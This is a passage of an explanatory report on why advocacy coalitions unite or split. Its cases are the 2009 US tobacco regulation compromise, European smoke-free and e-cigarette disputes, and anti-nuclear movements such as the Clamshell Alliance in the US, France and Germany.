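| State and local law | States can restrict marketing, sale and use | They cannot set their own product standards, except for fire safety |
| Packs and marketing | Large graphic warnings, and the 1996 rules on marketing to young people | Free samples of smokeless tobacco remain legal at some events |
| Scientific advice | A committee of 12 reviews proposed rules | Three non-voting seats go to manufacturers and growers |

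Glantz and colleagues were willing to accept some of these concessions, such as the rule that the FDA could not ban cigarettes. They objected to the industry's seats on the committee, which they thought indefensible after the racketeering judgment. They also objected that, before setting a standard, the FDA would have to consider whether it was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. They expected companies to use these requirements in "years of lawsuits". Meanwhile, the company could describe its cigarettes as FDA-regulated.

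Opponents of the settlement pointed to earlier compromises with the industry. In 1965 Congress required warning labels and in exchange stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising. The labels helped companies in court, because smokers could not easily claim that nobody had warned them. In 1970 health advocates and the industry agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had been reducing sales more than the advertisements increased them. The clearest federal victory, the ban on smoking on flights, came without the industry's agreement.

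Their last complaint was that the health groups had negotiated most of the terms when Republicans looked likely to govern for years, and did not reopen negotiations after the 2008 election. The Senate vote gives this some support, since the bill got 19 more votes than it needed to end a filibuster. But an unknown number of those votes may have depended on Philip Morris's support for the bill.

Glantz and colleagues acknowledged that the groups that made the compromise believed there was no other way to get FDA authority. These groups could point to the failed attempts of 1998 and 2004. They could also say that the industry's three seats carried no votes, that companies have such seats on other FDA committees, and that the law gave states back a power they had lost in 1965.

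The FDA's record since then supports some of the criticism. The agency issued graphic warnings in 2011, but tobacco companies sued, and a federal appeals court struck the warnings down the next year. It issued new ones in 2020, and a judge in Texas blocked those in January 2025. The agency did not formally propose a limit on nicotine until that month, more than fifteen years after it got the power to set one. The fear about the advisory committee was mostly misplaced. In 2011 the committee concluded, against the manufacturers' wishes, that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

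A tougher statute might not have changed much of this. The court rejected the first warnings on First Amendment grounds, which Congress cannot override by statute. In 1997 the industry had offered to waive its rights over advertising. The power left to the states has proved valuable, since Massachusetts and California used it to ban the sale of menthol cigarettes, and the courts let California's law stand when RJ Reynolds challenged it.

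The compromise appears to have done the most harm on menthol. Congress itself banned fruit and sweet flavours, and those cigarettes were gone by the autumn of 2009, but it left the decision on menthol to the FDA. About 70% of the cigarettes African Americans smoked contained menthol. The FDA took until April 2022 to propose a ban, the Biden administration put off the final decision in an election year, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

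## Smoke-free laws and e-cigarettes: one movement united, then divided

Ten years after American health groups split over the 1997 settlement, European groups stayed together while campaigning for smoke-free workplaces, bars and restaurants. By 2014 some of these groups were publicly disagreeing about e-cigarettes. The movement and its main adversary had changed little in between, so comparing the two disputes helps to show what had kept the groups united.

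### The European smoke-free campaign

In 2007 the European Commission asked how the EU should protect people from secondhand smoke. In November 2009 the national governments adopted a recommendation that every member state provide effective protection in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport. The recommendation came close to what health groups had asked for, but it was not binding.

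*Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* (Weishaar, Amos and Collin, 2015) reconstructed the campaign from about 200 documents, 176 responses to the Commission's consultation and interviews with 35 people, including 18 from health organisations and four from the tobacco industry. It treated two organisations as linked if one named the other as a partner, if their responses shared at least three references, or if software found one response at least 40% identical to the other. The main network divided into a cluster of 64 health-related organisations that wanted a comprehensive policy and a cluster of 24 tobacco organisations that wanted wide exemptions.

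*Tobacco Control and Health Advocacy in the European Union* (Weishaar, Collin and Amos, 2015), a companion paper on the health side, describes an alliance of anti-smoking groups, research institutes, doctors' associations and drug companies that sold products for quitting. The drug companies helped pay for events in the European Parliament. Members kept to two messages: smoke-free rules should have no exemptions, and officials should keep the tobacco industry out of the policy process. Health groups objected even to sharing a consultation meeting with cigarette makers, and the Commission held two.

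The alliance was less unanimous than it looked. About half its members wanted a binding law, while the other half asked for a recommendation because they thought it was more likely to succeed. Strictly speaking, this disagreement counts as fragmentation, but members gave it much less prominence than the two messages they shared.

Both messages came from the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty of 2003. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* (Reubi and Berridge, 2016) reports that it was the first health treaty negotiated under the WHO and that an international coalition of campaign groups made it possible. Guidelines to Article 8 call for completely smoke-free indoor spaces, and Article 5.3 requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. The treaty, which one advocate called "a good blueprint", already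 specified which rules to seek, whereas opponents of a product usually have to choose among many.

The treaty also made compromise less attractive. Cigarette makers proposed an EU-wide ban that exempted bars, restaurants, private clubs and special smoking rooms, a concession that might have won over moderates. But the guidelines ruled it out, and health groups could cite studies showing that ventilation and smoking rooms did not protect people. The health cluster kept supporting a comprehensive policy.

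Members said they also stayed united because they saw the industry as "a clear and tangible enemy" that would exploit any disagreement, and because they trusted each other. Leading campaigners had discussed EU policy in regular conference calls since the 1990s, and in 2005 they set up an office in Brussels, the Smokefree Partnership, to coordinate the work. In 1997, by contrast, one American advocate had entered talks without consulting the others.

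In this dispute, it was the industry that split. Most cigarette makers followed their European trade association, and several national associations submitted almost identical texts. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, instead supported a total smoking ban in places such as shops, banks and hospitals, and used its response to promote smokeless tobacco. Other businesses kept their distance. The European hotel and restaurant association could not reconcile members from countries that already had smoking bans with those from countries that did not, and some ventilation companies refused any contact with the tobacco industry for fear of looking like its allies.

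It is harder to say how much the health alliance achieved. The EU had no power to impose smoking bans on its members, so tobacco companies had little to fear. One of their representatives recalled that "the pressure came off the cooker" once a binding law was out of reach. Only 35 tobacco-related organisations responded to the consultation, whereas a later proposal for binding rules on tobacco products drew more than 2,300 industry responses. Ireland had gone smoke-free in 2004 and other countries had followed. *Best of enemies* (Weishaar, Amos and Collin, 2015) also points to the strong commitment of EU decision-makers. The interviewees were explaining a victory in hindsight, and the study had no defeated campaign for comparison.

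*An Examination of Two Policy Networks Involved in Advancing Smokefree Policy Initiatives* (Moreland-Russell and Carothers, 2015), a small American study, does compare a successful campaign with a failed one. People in the Kansas City network, which won smoke-free rules, were in contact with more than five others on average, compared with just over two in St. Louis, where the campaign failed. But a campaign that is winning also attracts contacts, so success may explain some of the difference. The European evidence supports the modest claim that unity helped the alliance set the terms of a text many governments already wanted.

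### What e-cigarettes changed

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. They date from 2003, the same year as the treaty, so the treaty contained no agreed programme for dealing with them.

In *E-Cigarettes*, Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019) examined how Scottish health organisations responded to proposals that became law in 2016. They analysed consultation responses from 90 of these organisations and interviewed 25 people, 18 of whom worked for health-focused organisations.

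Participants thought the tobacco control movement had lost its unity. An academic recalled that in earlier campaigns "we knew who the enemy was". A health professional with 20 years in tobacco control had "never known an issue to cause the divisiveness that this has caused", and others described insults and lost friendships. In 2014 two groups of specialists had sent the head of the WHO rival letters for and against regulating e-cigarettes. One public health professional could not remember anybody even attempting a joint statement.

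Their written responses show much less conflict. The table gives the number of health organisations on each side of six proposals.

| Proposal | For | Against | No clear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 18 | 84 | 1 | 5 |
| No sales from vending machines | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Regulation of advertising | 76 | 4 | 10 |
| No vaping in enclosed public places | 54 | 11 | 25 |
| No advertising at the point of sale | 49 | 14 | 27 |
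| Buyers as well as shops liable for under-age sales | 38 | 23 | 29 |

The amount of disagreement over rules cannot explain why the European alliance thought of itself as united while the Scottish organisations thought of themselves as bitterly divided. The alliance had split about evenly on whether to ask for a law at all, whereas the Scottish organisations agreed by 84 to 1 on the age limit. But the European members disagreed about how to get something they all wanted, while the Scottish groups disagreed about whether e-cigarettes were a danger or a remedy, and whether the makers were still the enemy.

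The 2016 Act included the age limit, a register of retailers and advertising restrictions, but no general ban on vaping in enclosed public places. The Act thus broadly followed the areas of agreement, but interviewees believed the quarrel had weakened their influence and taken time and money from work on smoking.

Everyone in the Scottish interviews accepted that vaping does less harm than smoking. Supporters wanted smokers to switch and shops to be able to show them how. Critics feared that young people would take up vaping, that some would then move on to cigarettes, and that vaping would make smoking look normal again. They also distrusted the large tobacco companies, which had begun selling e-cigarettes and could now present themselves as partners in public health.

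Reasonable people could reach very different conclusions about vaping, as a simple calculation shows. A 2015 report for Public Health England, a government agency, put the harm of vaping at about 5% of the harm of smoking. Medical journals criticised the evidence for that figure. If the figure is right, a smoker who switches completely avoids 95% of the harm, which would offset the harm to 19 new vapers who would otherwise have used no nicotine.

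If vaping instead does 30% as much harm as smoking and a quarter of new vapers switch to smoking, each new vaper adds an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475 of a smoker's harm. Each smoker who switches to vaping removes only 0.7. The benefit disappears once there are about 1.5 new vapers for every smoker who switches. Nobody had the long-term data to tell which assumptions were closer to the truth.

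The groups also have different goals, so better data would not settle everything. An organisation that mainly wants fewer deaths from smoking can count a complete switch from cigarettes to e-cigarettes as a success. The Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking group, also wants to end nicotine addiction, so it can count the same switch as at most a partial success. In the Scottish consultation, health services were as likely as other organisations to back strict rules. This does not fit the simpler explanation that some Scottish supporters of e-cigarettes gave for the split, that people who treat smokers see the need for e-cigarettes.

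Supposedly safer tobacco products had caused arguments before e-cigarettes. Reubi and Berridge recount that experts at the smoking conferences of the 1960s and 1970s worried that promoting low-tar cigarettes would mislead smokers. In 2007 Philip Morris International argued for smokeless tobacco, but this did not split the European alliance. Respected health bodies such as Public Health England and the Royal College of Physicians did come to favour e-cigarettes, however, so critics could no longer dismiss the argument for them as the industry's.

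E-cigarettes do not always break up a coalition. In 2014, Dutch health charities founded an alliance that kept to measures from the WHO treaty and to protecting children. *Accelerating tobacco control at the national level with the Smoke-free Generation movement* (Willemsen and Been, 2022) reports that more than 100 organisations had endorsed the alliance by 2018. In 2020, the Netherlands extended its smoke-free rules to e-cigarettes. But that rule only covered where people could vape, and members did not have to agree on whether smokers should switch to e-cigarettes.

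The two disputes differed in other ways too. The European campaign was about a recommendation, and the Scottish one was about a binding law. Journalists were also very interested in e-cigarettes, and interviewees complained that reporters pushed them towards more extreme positions than they held.

### Whether industry money caused the split

Philip Morris had planned in Project Sunrise to divide its opponents, so it is natural to suspect that the industry paid for this division. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco* (2023) describes the best-known case of industry funding. In 2017 Philip Morris International created the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation focused on alternatives to cigarettes, products the company hoped to sell.

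The foundation's money does not explain how the split began, because the rival letters to the WHO came three years before the foundation, and the Scottish consultation had also closed by then. Earlier or hidden payments might have mattered, and Weishaar and colleagues say that researchers still need to examine conflicts of interest among health organisations. But money also fails to predict who took which side. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British charity, did not support a ban on vaping in public places, but its chief executive said that tobacco money had tainted the foundation.

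Opponents of e-cigarettes also had money. Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $300 million to the fight against e-cigarettes, and the groups it supports helped persuade five American states to ban flavoured ones. Commercial funding does not necessarily divide a movement, since drug companies with products to sell had helped pay for the united European campaign.

Money probably made the split harder to repair. In 2023 Cliff Douglas, a lawyer who had fought the tobacco industry for decades, took over the foundation. It cut its ties with Philip Morris International but accepted a final $122.5 million from the company, and former allies said it could not be independent. Michael Bloomberg had declined to meet Douglas and other experts who thought the campaign against vaping was doing harm.

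Campaigners do not divide over e-cigarettes as they did in 1997, and a group that was willing to compromise on one product may refuse to on another. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, once the group most willing to bargain with cigarette makers, now works to restrict e-cigarettes. Scott Ballin, who warned in 1998 that the Senate's toughness was a trap, wants vaping regulated but told the Chronicle that campaigners should not "destroy an industry" that could hasten the end of cigarettes.

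### Three countries, three sets of rules

By late 2026 the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom had very different rules for e-cigarettes.

| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where adults can buy them legally | Shops, if the FDA has authorised the product | Pharmacies only | Ordinary shops |
| Flavours | Mostly tobacco and menthol, with a few fruit flavours since May 2026; some states ban flavours | Tobacco, mint and menthol | Many, with limits under consideration |
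| What leading health groups want | Fewer flavoured products | No wider sales | Vapes for adult smokers, strict limits on marketing to children |

The largest health groups mostly agreed about flavoured e-cigarettes but still lost. The FDA authorised Juul's menthol e-cigarettes in July 2025 and its first fruit-flavoured ones, made by Glas, in May 2026. Health groups condemned the second decision. According to *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026), the agency conceded in a memo that the fruit flavours were not significantly better than tobacco flavour at helping smokers quit, but it excused Glas from that test because the company's age locks make use by young people unlikely. In August an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals of more than 1.2 million other flavoured products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

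Australian adults can buy a month's supply of vapes after talking to a pharmacist. A government office estimates that 95.7% of the vapes sold in the country are illegal, according to *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026) from Clearing the Air, a news site sympathetic to vaping. The Senate committee's majority blamed the pharmacy rule, but Labor and Green senators dissented. In October, after two parties proposed cheaper cigarettes and wider vape sales, health bodies wrote to every federal parliamentarian to oppose the plans (Haggan, 2026, *‘Slashing tobacco excise and weakening vaping laws is not the solution’*). Some doctors and pharmacists, however, want easier access to vapes for quitting smoking (Cook, 2026, *Call for better access to therapeutic vapes as quit-smoking demand grows*).

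In the UK the movement has partly reunited. Single-use vapes became illegal to sell in June 2025, and the Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. Anyone born in 2009 or later will never be able to buy cigarettes legally. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) lists the first new limits on vapes, including bans on free samples and on selling nicotine-free vapes to children. Stop-smoking services can still supply vapes to adults.

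ASH, one of the four organisations that had not supported advertising rules in Scotland, now backs the Tobacco and Vapes Act. In *The Tobacco and Vapes Act*, it reports strong support for the law from the health community. Both camps could accept a law that protected children and left vapes available to adult smokers. Philip Morris International's UK head, Nixon (2026), also praised the law in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, calling it a step forward.

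The Act gave ministers powers to settle some of the hardest questions later. By the end of October 2026 the government had not decided which flavours to restrict or where to ban vaping. The Scottish organisations had disagreed about vaping bans a decade earlier.

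## Nuclear power in the United States, France and Germany

In the tobacco disputes, the industry usually had the easier task of blocking new laws. With nuclear power, the opponents often had the easier task, because a company needs a site, a licence and very large loans to build a reactor, and they could win by denying it any one of these. Most opponents agreed that nobody should build the reactors but quarrelled over how to prevent it, even though their advantage should have made them the more united side.

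### The American nuclear alliance

In 1946 the US government gave itself a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. A 1954 law let private companies in, according to a history by the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC then had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. A single committee of both chambers of Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had exclusive authority over nuclear matters. State regulators let utilities charge customers for the cost of whatever they built, plus a profit. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, calls this "a de facto insurance policy" for companies trying an experimental technology.

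*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for an influential book on political agendas, uses nuclear power as its main example of how such alliances rise and collapse. Baumgartner and Jones call such an alliance a policy monopoly. It combines institutions that limit who takes part with an attractive idea that justifies leaving decisions to those few (Cairney, 2011, *Punctuated Equilibrium*). In the 1950s the idea was that nuclear power would provide peaceful, modern electricity "too cheap to meter". Once the public had accepted it, reporters and most politicians lost interest, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the nuclear industry and a few members of Congress settled the details.

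From the late 1960s, environmentalists, people living near proposed plants and some nuclear scientists began to question the safety of reactors. Those who got nowhere with the AEC's staff looked for other people with the power to decide, a tactic called venue shopping. They turned to licensing hearings, where the law let interested parties intervene, and to the courts and other congressional committees. Each new audience had its own priorities and attracted reporters, whose articles brought in further audiences. By the 1970s, negative articles had begun to outnumber positive ones. Some members of Congress tried to reverse the process. According to Cohen (1979), a 1977 bill would have removed contested issues from licensing cases. But Congress had already broken up the AEC in 1974, giving safety regulation to the NRC, and in 1977 it also abolished the Joint Committee.

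The alliance thus lost its control over nuclear policy, but its members did not start backing conflicting demands. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, published in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, reports a 1983 survey in which most regulators, congressional leaders, outside experts and financiers still supported nuclear energy. Apart from the dissenting scientists, the proponents remained fairly cohesive, but they had to make their case to many more people who could say no.

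### The Clamshell Alliance

Activists founded the Clamshell Alliance in July 1976, the month work began on two reactors at Seabrook, a small town on the New Hampshire coast. *Clamshell Alliance*, a report in the radical newspaper *Fifth Estate*, describes the alliance's members as angry that a federal agency had approved the plant's cooling system, and ready to give up on the courts. Their founding statement committed them to stopping the plant by non-violent direct action, including occupying the site. It also asserted the right of local citizens to decide the future of their communities. Nobody seems to have worried at first that these two aims might conflict.

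Police arrested 18 people at the Seabrook site on 1 August 1976 and 180 three weeks later. The third occupation, on 30 April 1977, led to 1,415 arrests. Clamshell had told the police its plans and had trained everyone who took part. Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024), a participant's account, explains that each person joined an "affinity group" of eight to fifteen people so that nobody got lost in the crowd. Each group carried its own food, shelter and medical supplies for up to four days, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*. Most of those arrested refused to pay $500 bail and were held in jails and National Guard armouries, where the prisoners did more training. The state held them for up to two weeks, then released the last 550 because of the cost.

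Clamshell made decisions by consensus, so a proposal passed only if nobody blocked it. Representatives took each proposal from the Coordinating Committee to local activists, discussed it with them and brought back an answer. This worked well among a few dozen people who knew each other. If each affinity group had a 1% chance of objecting strongly enough to block a proposal, about 90% of proposals would pass with ten groups, but only about 5% with 300. By the spring of 1978 Clamshell had trained more than 5,000 people, enough for over 300 groups. The real odds of passing were better than this because discussion changes minds, but each added group could still block a proposal.

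Consensus also favours members who are content with existing policy, because that policy stays in force when a meeting cannot agree. In 1978 the members of Clamshell could not agree about cutting the fence around the site. Some thought they had to cut it to occupy the plant, and a few wanted to destroy property as a challenge to the state. Others considered fence-cutting a form of violence, or feared it would lose them public support. Both camps quoted the founding statement, which approved of means that "put life before property". The fence-cutters could not get their tactic adopted while any committed pacifist objected, so they had to persuade every opponent, give in or leave. Under majority rule they could have tried to win the next vote.

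*The Grapes of Rath*, a memoir by a member of the Clamshell Alliance's Coordinating Committee, describes how the state used the group's quarrel over fences. Thomas Rath, the state's attorney general, knew about the quarrel because state police had been spying on the group. Clamshell planned its largest occupation yet for 24 June 1978. Rath offered a legal rally on the site instead, and he told the press about the offer before he told Clamshell.

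The committee consulted the local groups and turned him down. Then newspapers began to predict a violent invasion. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* adds that some residents received threats of retaliation if they let occupiers camp on their land. All but one of the landowners who had promised space withdrew, and the members who lived near Seabrook said they could not support an occupation that their neighbours did not want. At an emergency meeting, the committee accepted the rally with the consent of everyone in the room. It did not ask the local groups again, so thousands of people who had spent months preparing had no say. The committee relied on a procedure that Clamshell had adopted that spring in case police arrested the committee.

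The rally drew at least 18,000 people, including many local residents who would never have risked arrest. The rally was a partial concession. Residents and moderates got a peaceful event and the state avoided arresting thousands of people, but those who wanted to occupy the site got nothing. Rath's offer differed in one respect from the industry offers in the tobacco dispute, because he conceded nothing about the reactors.

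Angry Clamshell members first formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy and then a separate organisation, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. In October 1979 about 2,500 people tried to break through the fence, and police drove them back with tear gas and a fire hose. Clamshell tried to end the split early in 1980. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*, Clamshell agreed after two days of meetings to support any protest without "violence against people", which many members took as an endorsement of the Coalition for Direct Action's methods.

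The coalition tried again that May. The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook* reported that members of 57 groups were likely to come, but only about 1,500 people did. As Shipp reported in *New Hampshire thwarts occupation of nuclear site*, state police from five states and a National Guard battalion used clubs, dogs, mace and fire hoses to keep them out.

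In the memoir, the committee member defends accepting the rally and argues that the disunity would have destroyed Clamshell anyway. The member had sided with the local residents, but other evidence also suggests this. A letter writer in Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* complained that Clamshell had never been involved in real mass occupations. The committee member also blames a belief that each occupation would be ten times larger than the last. The first three had roughly followed that pattern, and the next would have needed about 14,000 people willing to go to jail. Members argued about tactics for this occupation while neglecting the neighbours whose land they needed.

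### Why only one reactor opened

Seabrook's first reactor began commercial operation in August 1990, fourteen years after construction started, and still runs. The owners stopped work on the second reactor in 1984 and later cancelled it. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the project's lead utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. Opponents could reasonably call this a partial victory, although the occupations themselves never delayed construction for long.

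Much of the American nuclear industry's trouble had economic causes unrelated to protest. Before the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade. Over the next ten years it grew by only about a quarter, and interest rates rose. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, most of them at sites that protesters had never occupied.

Politics also made Seabrook more expensive, mainly through a law about electricity bills. Hugh Gallen won the governorship in 1978 after opposing charges to customers for a plant that did not yet produce power, and he signed a ban on them the next year. Clamshell members had also campaigned for the ban. The utility now had to keep borrowing until the plant opened, which made every delay costly. A dollar borrowed at 12% grows to $1.76 in five years and $3.11 in ten.

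After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, federal regulators required evacuation plans for nuclear plants. Part of the evacuation zone for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire lay in Massachusetts, whose governor refused to take part in the planning. The reactor was ready in 1986, but the dispute kept it idle for more than three years.

Some scholars argue that American utilities gave up on nuclear power for economic reasons. Kolb responds in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* that the economics depended partly on politics, since lawsuits, hearings and new safety rules lengthened construction. Both explanations fit Seabrook. Slower growth in demand and high interest rates would have hurt the project anyway, and the ban on charging customers before the plant was running made it harder for the project to survive them. The occupations may have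 helped opponents by making the plant a statewide issue, though nobody can say by how much. The campaign over bills, which needed ratepayers rather than people willing to occupy the site, probably did more damage to the project.

The cancellations also help explain why proponents looked so united. A utility could abandon a reactor by telling its shareholders that it no longer needed the power. It did not have to criticise nuclear energy or support a restriction, so it avoided open disagreement with other proponents. Activists who gave up on site occupations could not do so as quietly.

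### Kitschelt's comparison of four democracies

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt asked why similar movements had such different results across countries. He compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany on two features of the state. One was openness to challengers, which depends on such things as the number of parties, the independence of the legislature and new groups' access to officials. The other was the government's capacity to carry out its chosen policy. Centralised governments with influence over energy companies have more of this capacity, and independent courts reduce it.

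| | Open to challengers? | Able to carry out policy? | Outcome he attributed to this | Average delay to plants by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Strong | Opponents worked through parties and official channels, and policy changed substantially | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | Weak | Opponents won better procedures, but policy stalled | 86 months |
| France | No | Strong | Opponents turned to confrontation and won little | 16 months |
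| West Germany | No | Weak | Opponents mixed confrontation with lawsuits, policy stalled, and pressure grew for a new party | 56 months |

The delays correlate more closely with the state's capacity to carry out policy than with its openness to opponents. Plants ran years late in both weak states, the United States and West Germany, whether or not officials listened to opponents. Kitschelt also considered a rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power most firmly where there are no strong oil companies. This fits France and the United States, but Sweden and West Germany also had weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power.

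Four countries are too few to establish a general rule, and even the classification of West Germany is open to dispute. Kolb counts it among the most open states. He and Kitschelt agree that it had federalism and judicial review, but Kolb includes these in his index of openness, while Kitschelt treated them as reasons the German state had trouble carrying out its plans. Rucht compared the United States, France and West Germany in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* and also found the idea of political opportunity too simple.

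Kolb's study covers 18 countries up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. For each country, he calculated the share of reactors planned by the government or utilities that were never completed or were later shut down, leaving out those closed for purely technical or economic reasons. A country that planned 20 reactors and lost eight of them to opposition would score 40%. This method requires judging why each reactor was abandoned or closed, which scholars dispute, but it is better than counting reactors because a country with few may never have wanted many.

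The strength of the movement had no significant correlation with this score. The French movement was among the strongest in Europe but failed, while the Dutch movement was moderate in size and largely succeeded. Divisions among political parties had the strongest correlation with the score, and hostile public opinion also mattered. Opponents did best in countries such as Denmark and Ireland, which had not yet built any nuclear power plants.

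With only 18 countries to compare, Kolb could not fully separate several overlapping causes, and a movement may itself divide parties. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter on European countries, reaches the compatible conclusion that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are sufficient to change nuclear policy.

### France and West Germany

France imported 75% of its energy and West Germany 58%, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Both countries responded to the 1973 oil crisis by planning many more reactors, and both had large protest movements in which a minority turned violent.

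In France, about 20,000 people demonstrated in July 1976 against a planned fast-breeder reactor at Creys-Malville. A year later, 40,000 to 60,000 came. Some fought with police, and a police grenade killed a demonstrator. Kolb reports that the movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered. As ordinary supporters stayed away, the remaining militants turned to more disruptive tactics.

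French opponents also had few other ways to challenge nuclear power. Groups filed suits against more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, but France had no atomic energy law setting out safety principles, so judges mostly considered whether officials had followed the correct procedure. The groups lost almost every case, and when one court sided with them, a higher court reversed the decision within months. The Socialist Party was divided, but it mostly debated who should own the nuclear industry and who would profit from it. After winning power in 1981, the Socialists cancelled a bitterly contested plant at Plogoff in Brittany and built most of the others.

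West German opponents had their first success at Wyhl, a village near the French border. In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police removed them, but several thousand returned. In March a court in Freiburg barred construction during a legal challenge because it did not believe that waiting would cause an electricity shortage. The protesters stayed for most of the year, until the state government agreed to a pause.

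Late in 1976 about 10,000 demonstrators gathered at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, and some of them fought the police. The movement then fragmented, much as Clamshell later did. Some factions took up sabotage, while others preferred lawsuits, scientific argument or elections. But the German movement kept its mass support, and between July 1977 and July 1982 the authorities issued no construction licence for a nuclear plant.

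The difference was that several of these factions found powerful people willing to act on their demands. State branches of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, began to adopt anti-nuclear positions. In 1976 parliament tightened the atomic law to require every safety precaution that science and technology allowed, leaving judges to decide what that meant. In 1977 courts suspended construction at Brokdorf and three other sites. The Brokdorf judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. As in the United States, opponents gained more from a split among those in power than they could have gained from their own unity.

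The lawsuits permanently stopped only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly and closed after two decades of litigation. Their larger effect was delay, because officials spent longer on each permit to make it "court-proof". Builders also needed more material and labour to meet stricter standards. A 1981 estimate that Kolb cites put the cost of German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 without the court orders and changes in safety rules. Some of that difference came from rules that may have made reactors safer.

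The opponents who chose elections formed the Greens, who entered the national parliament in 1983 and joined a federal government with the Social Democrats in 1998. In 2000 that government agreed with the utilities to limit how long each reactor could run, and it made the limits law in 2002. The utilities disliked the phase-out but accepted it because it was orderly and gave them years of undisturbed operation. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a student thesis, recounts how the same coalition reversed itself after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 and set 2022 as the deadline for closing the last reactors. After Russia cut its gas deliveries, the government kept the last three open for a few extra months, until 15 April 2023.

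Germany's last reactors closed almost half a century after the occupation at Wyhl. The Fukushima accident settled the timing, but Britain, France and the United States did little in response beyond reviewing safety. Germany already had a party that could gain votes from the accident and a phase-out law that the government could return to.

### Environmentalists and climate change

Climate change gave environmental groups a new reason to disagree, because a reactor produces almost no carbon dioxide while it runs. In 2013 four well-known climate scientists, including James Hansen, published a letter urging environmentalists to drop their opposition to nuclear power. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of reactor safety since the 1970s, argued that existing plants deserved public support if they met high safety standards. But in January 2019 more than 600 groups asked Congress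 to exclude nuclear power from any plan for renewable energy. Several of the largest environmental organisations did not sign.

Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the Californian coast, has divided environmentalists twice. In the 1960s the leaders of the Sierra Club accepted the site to protect some dunes elsewhere. David Brower, the club's director, objected, lost his post in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth. Later the Abalone Alliance, a group modelled on Clamshell, blockaded the plant but did not stop it.

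In 2016 Pacific Gas and Electric agreed with Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and labour unions to close the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, in California, when their licences expired in 2024 and 2025. The agreement called for efficiency and clean energy to replace them. A heatwave in August 2020 caused rolling blackouts, and Governor Gavin Newsom later proposed keeping the plant open. Both environmental groups opposed the proposal, as did the Sierra Club. Supporters of an extension included Mothers for Nuclear, which two of the plant's employees had founded, and a group of scientists and entrepreneurs that included the former energy secretary Steven Chu.

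Supporters and opponents of keeping Diablo Canyon open disagreed mainly about what would replace it. The plant produces about 18 million megawatt-hours a year. A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so replacing all of that output with gas would raise emissions by about 7.2 million tonnes a year. The increase would be 1.8 million tonnes if clean sources replaced three-quarters of the output and gas the rest, and zero if clean sources replaced all of it. Supporters pointed out that New York had burned more gas after the last two reactors at Indian Point closed in 2020 and 2021. Opponents replied that spending money on an old plant near earthquake faults would delay the solar panels and batteries that could replace it. If they were right, the extension would save less carbon than this calculation suggests.

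Better forecasts could narrow this dispute but not end it. As with e-cigarettes, some campaigners see nuclear power as a remedy for a larger harm, while others want to eliminate it as an end in itself. A group founded to oppose a reactor also has more to explain to its members than other groups do if it changes its position.

The environmental groups had little effect on the result. In September 2022 the legislature voted to let the reactors run until 2029 and 2030 and to lend the company up to $1.4 billion. The vote was 69 to 3 in the Assembly and 31 to 1 in the Senate. Six years earlier, environmental groups had helped arrange the closure, but the owner had wanted it too.

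Politicians in Washington have largely reunited behind nuclear power. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Pielke, a political scientist, has proposed a new joint committee of Congress for nuclear energy, with nine members from each chamber.

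France, which never abandoned its programme, plans at least six new reactors. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has criticised the phase-out, but his government has not reopened any of the plants, and the companies that ran them say they have no interest in doing so.

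## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

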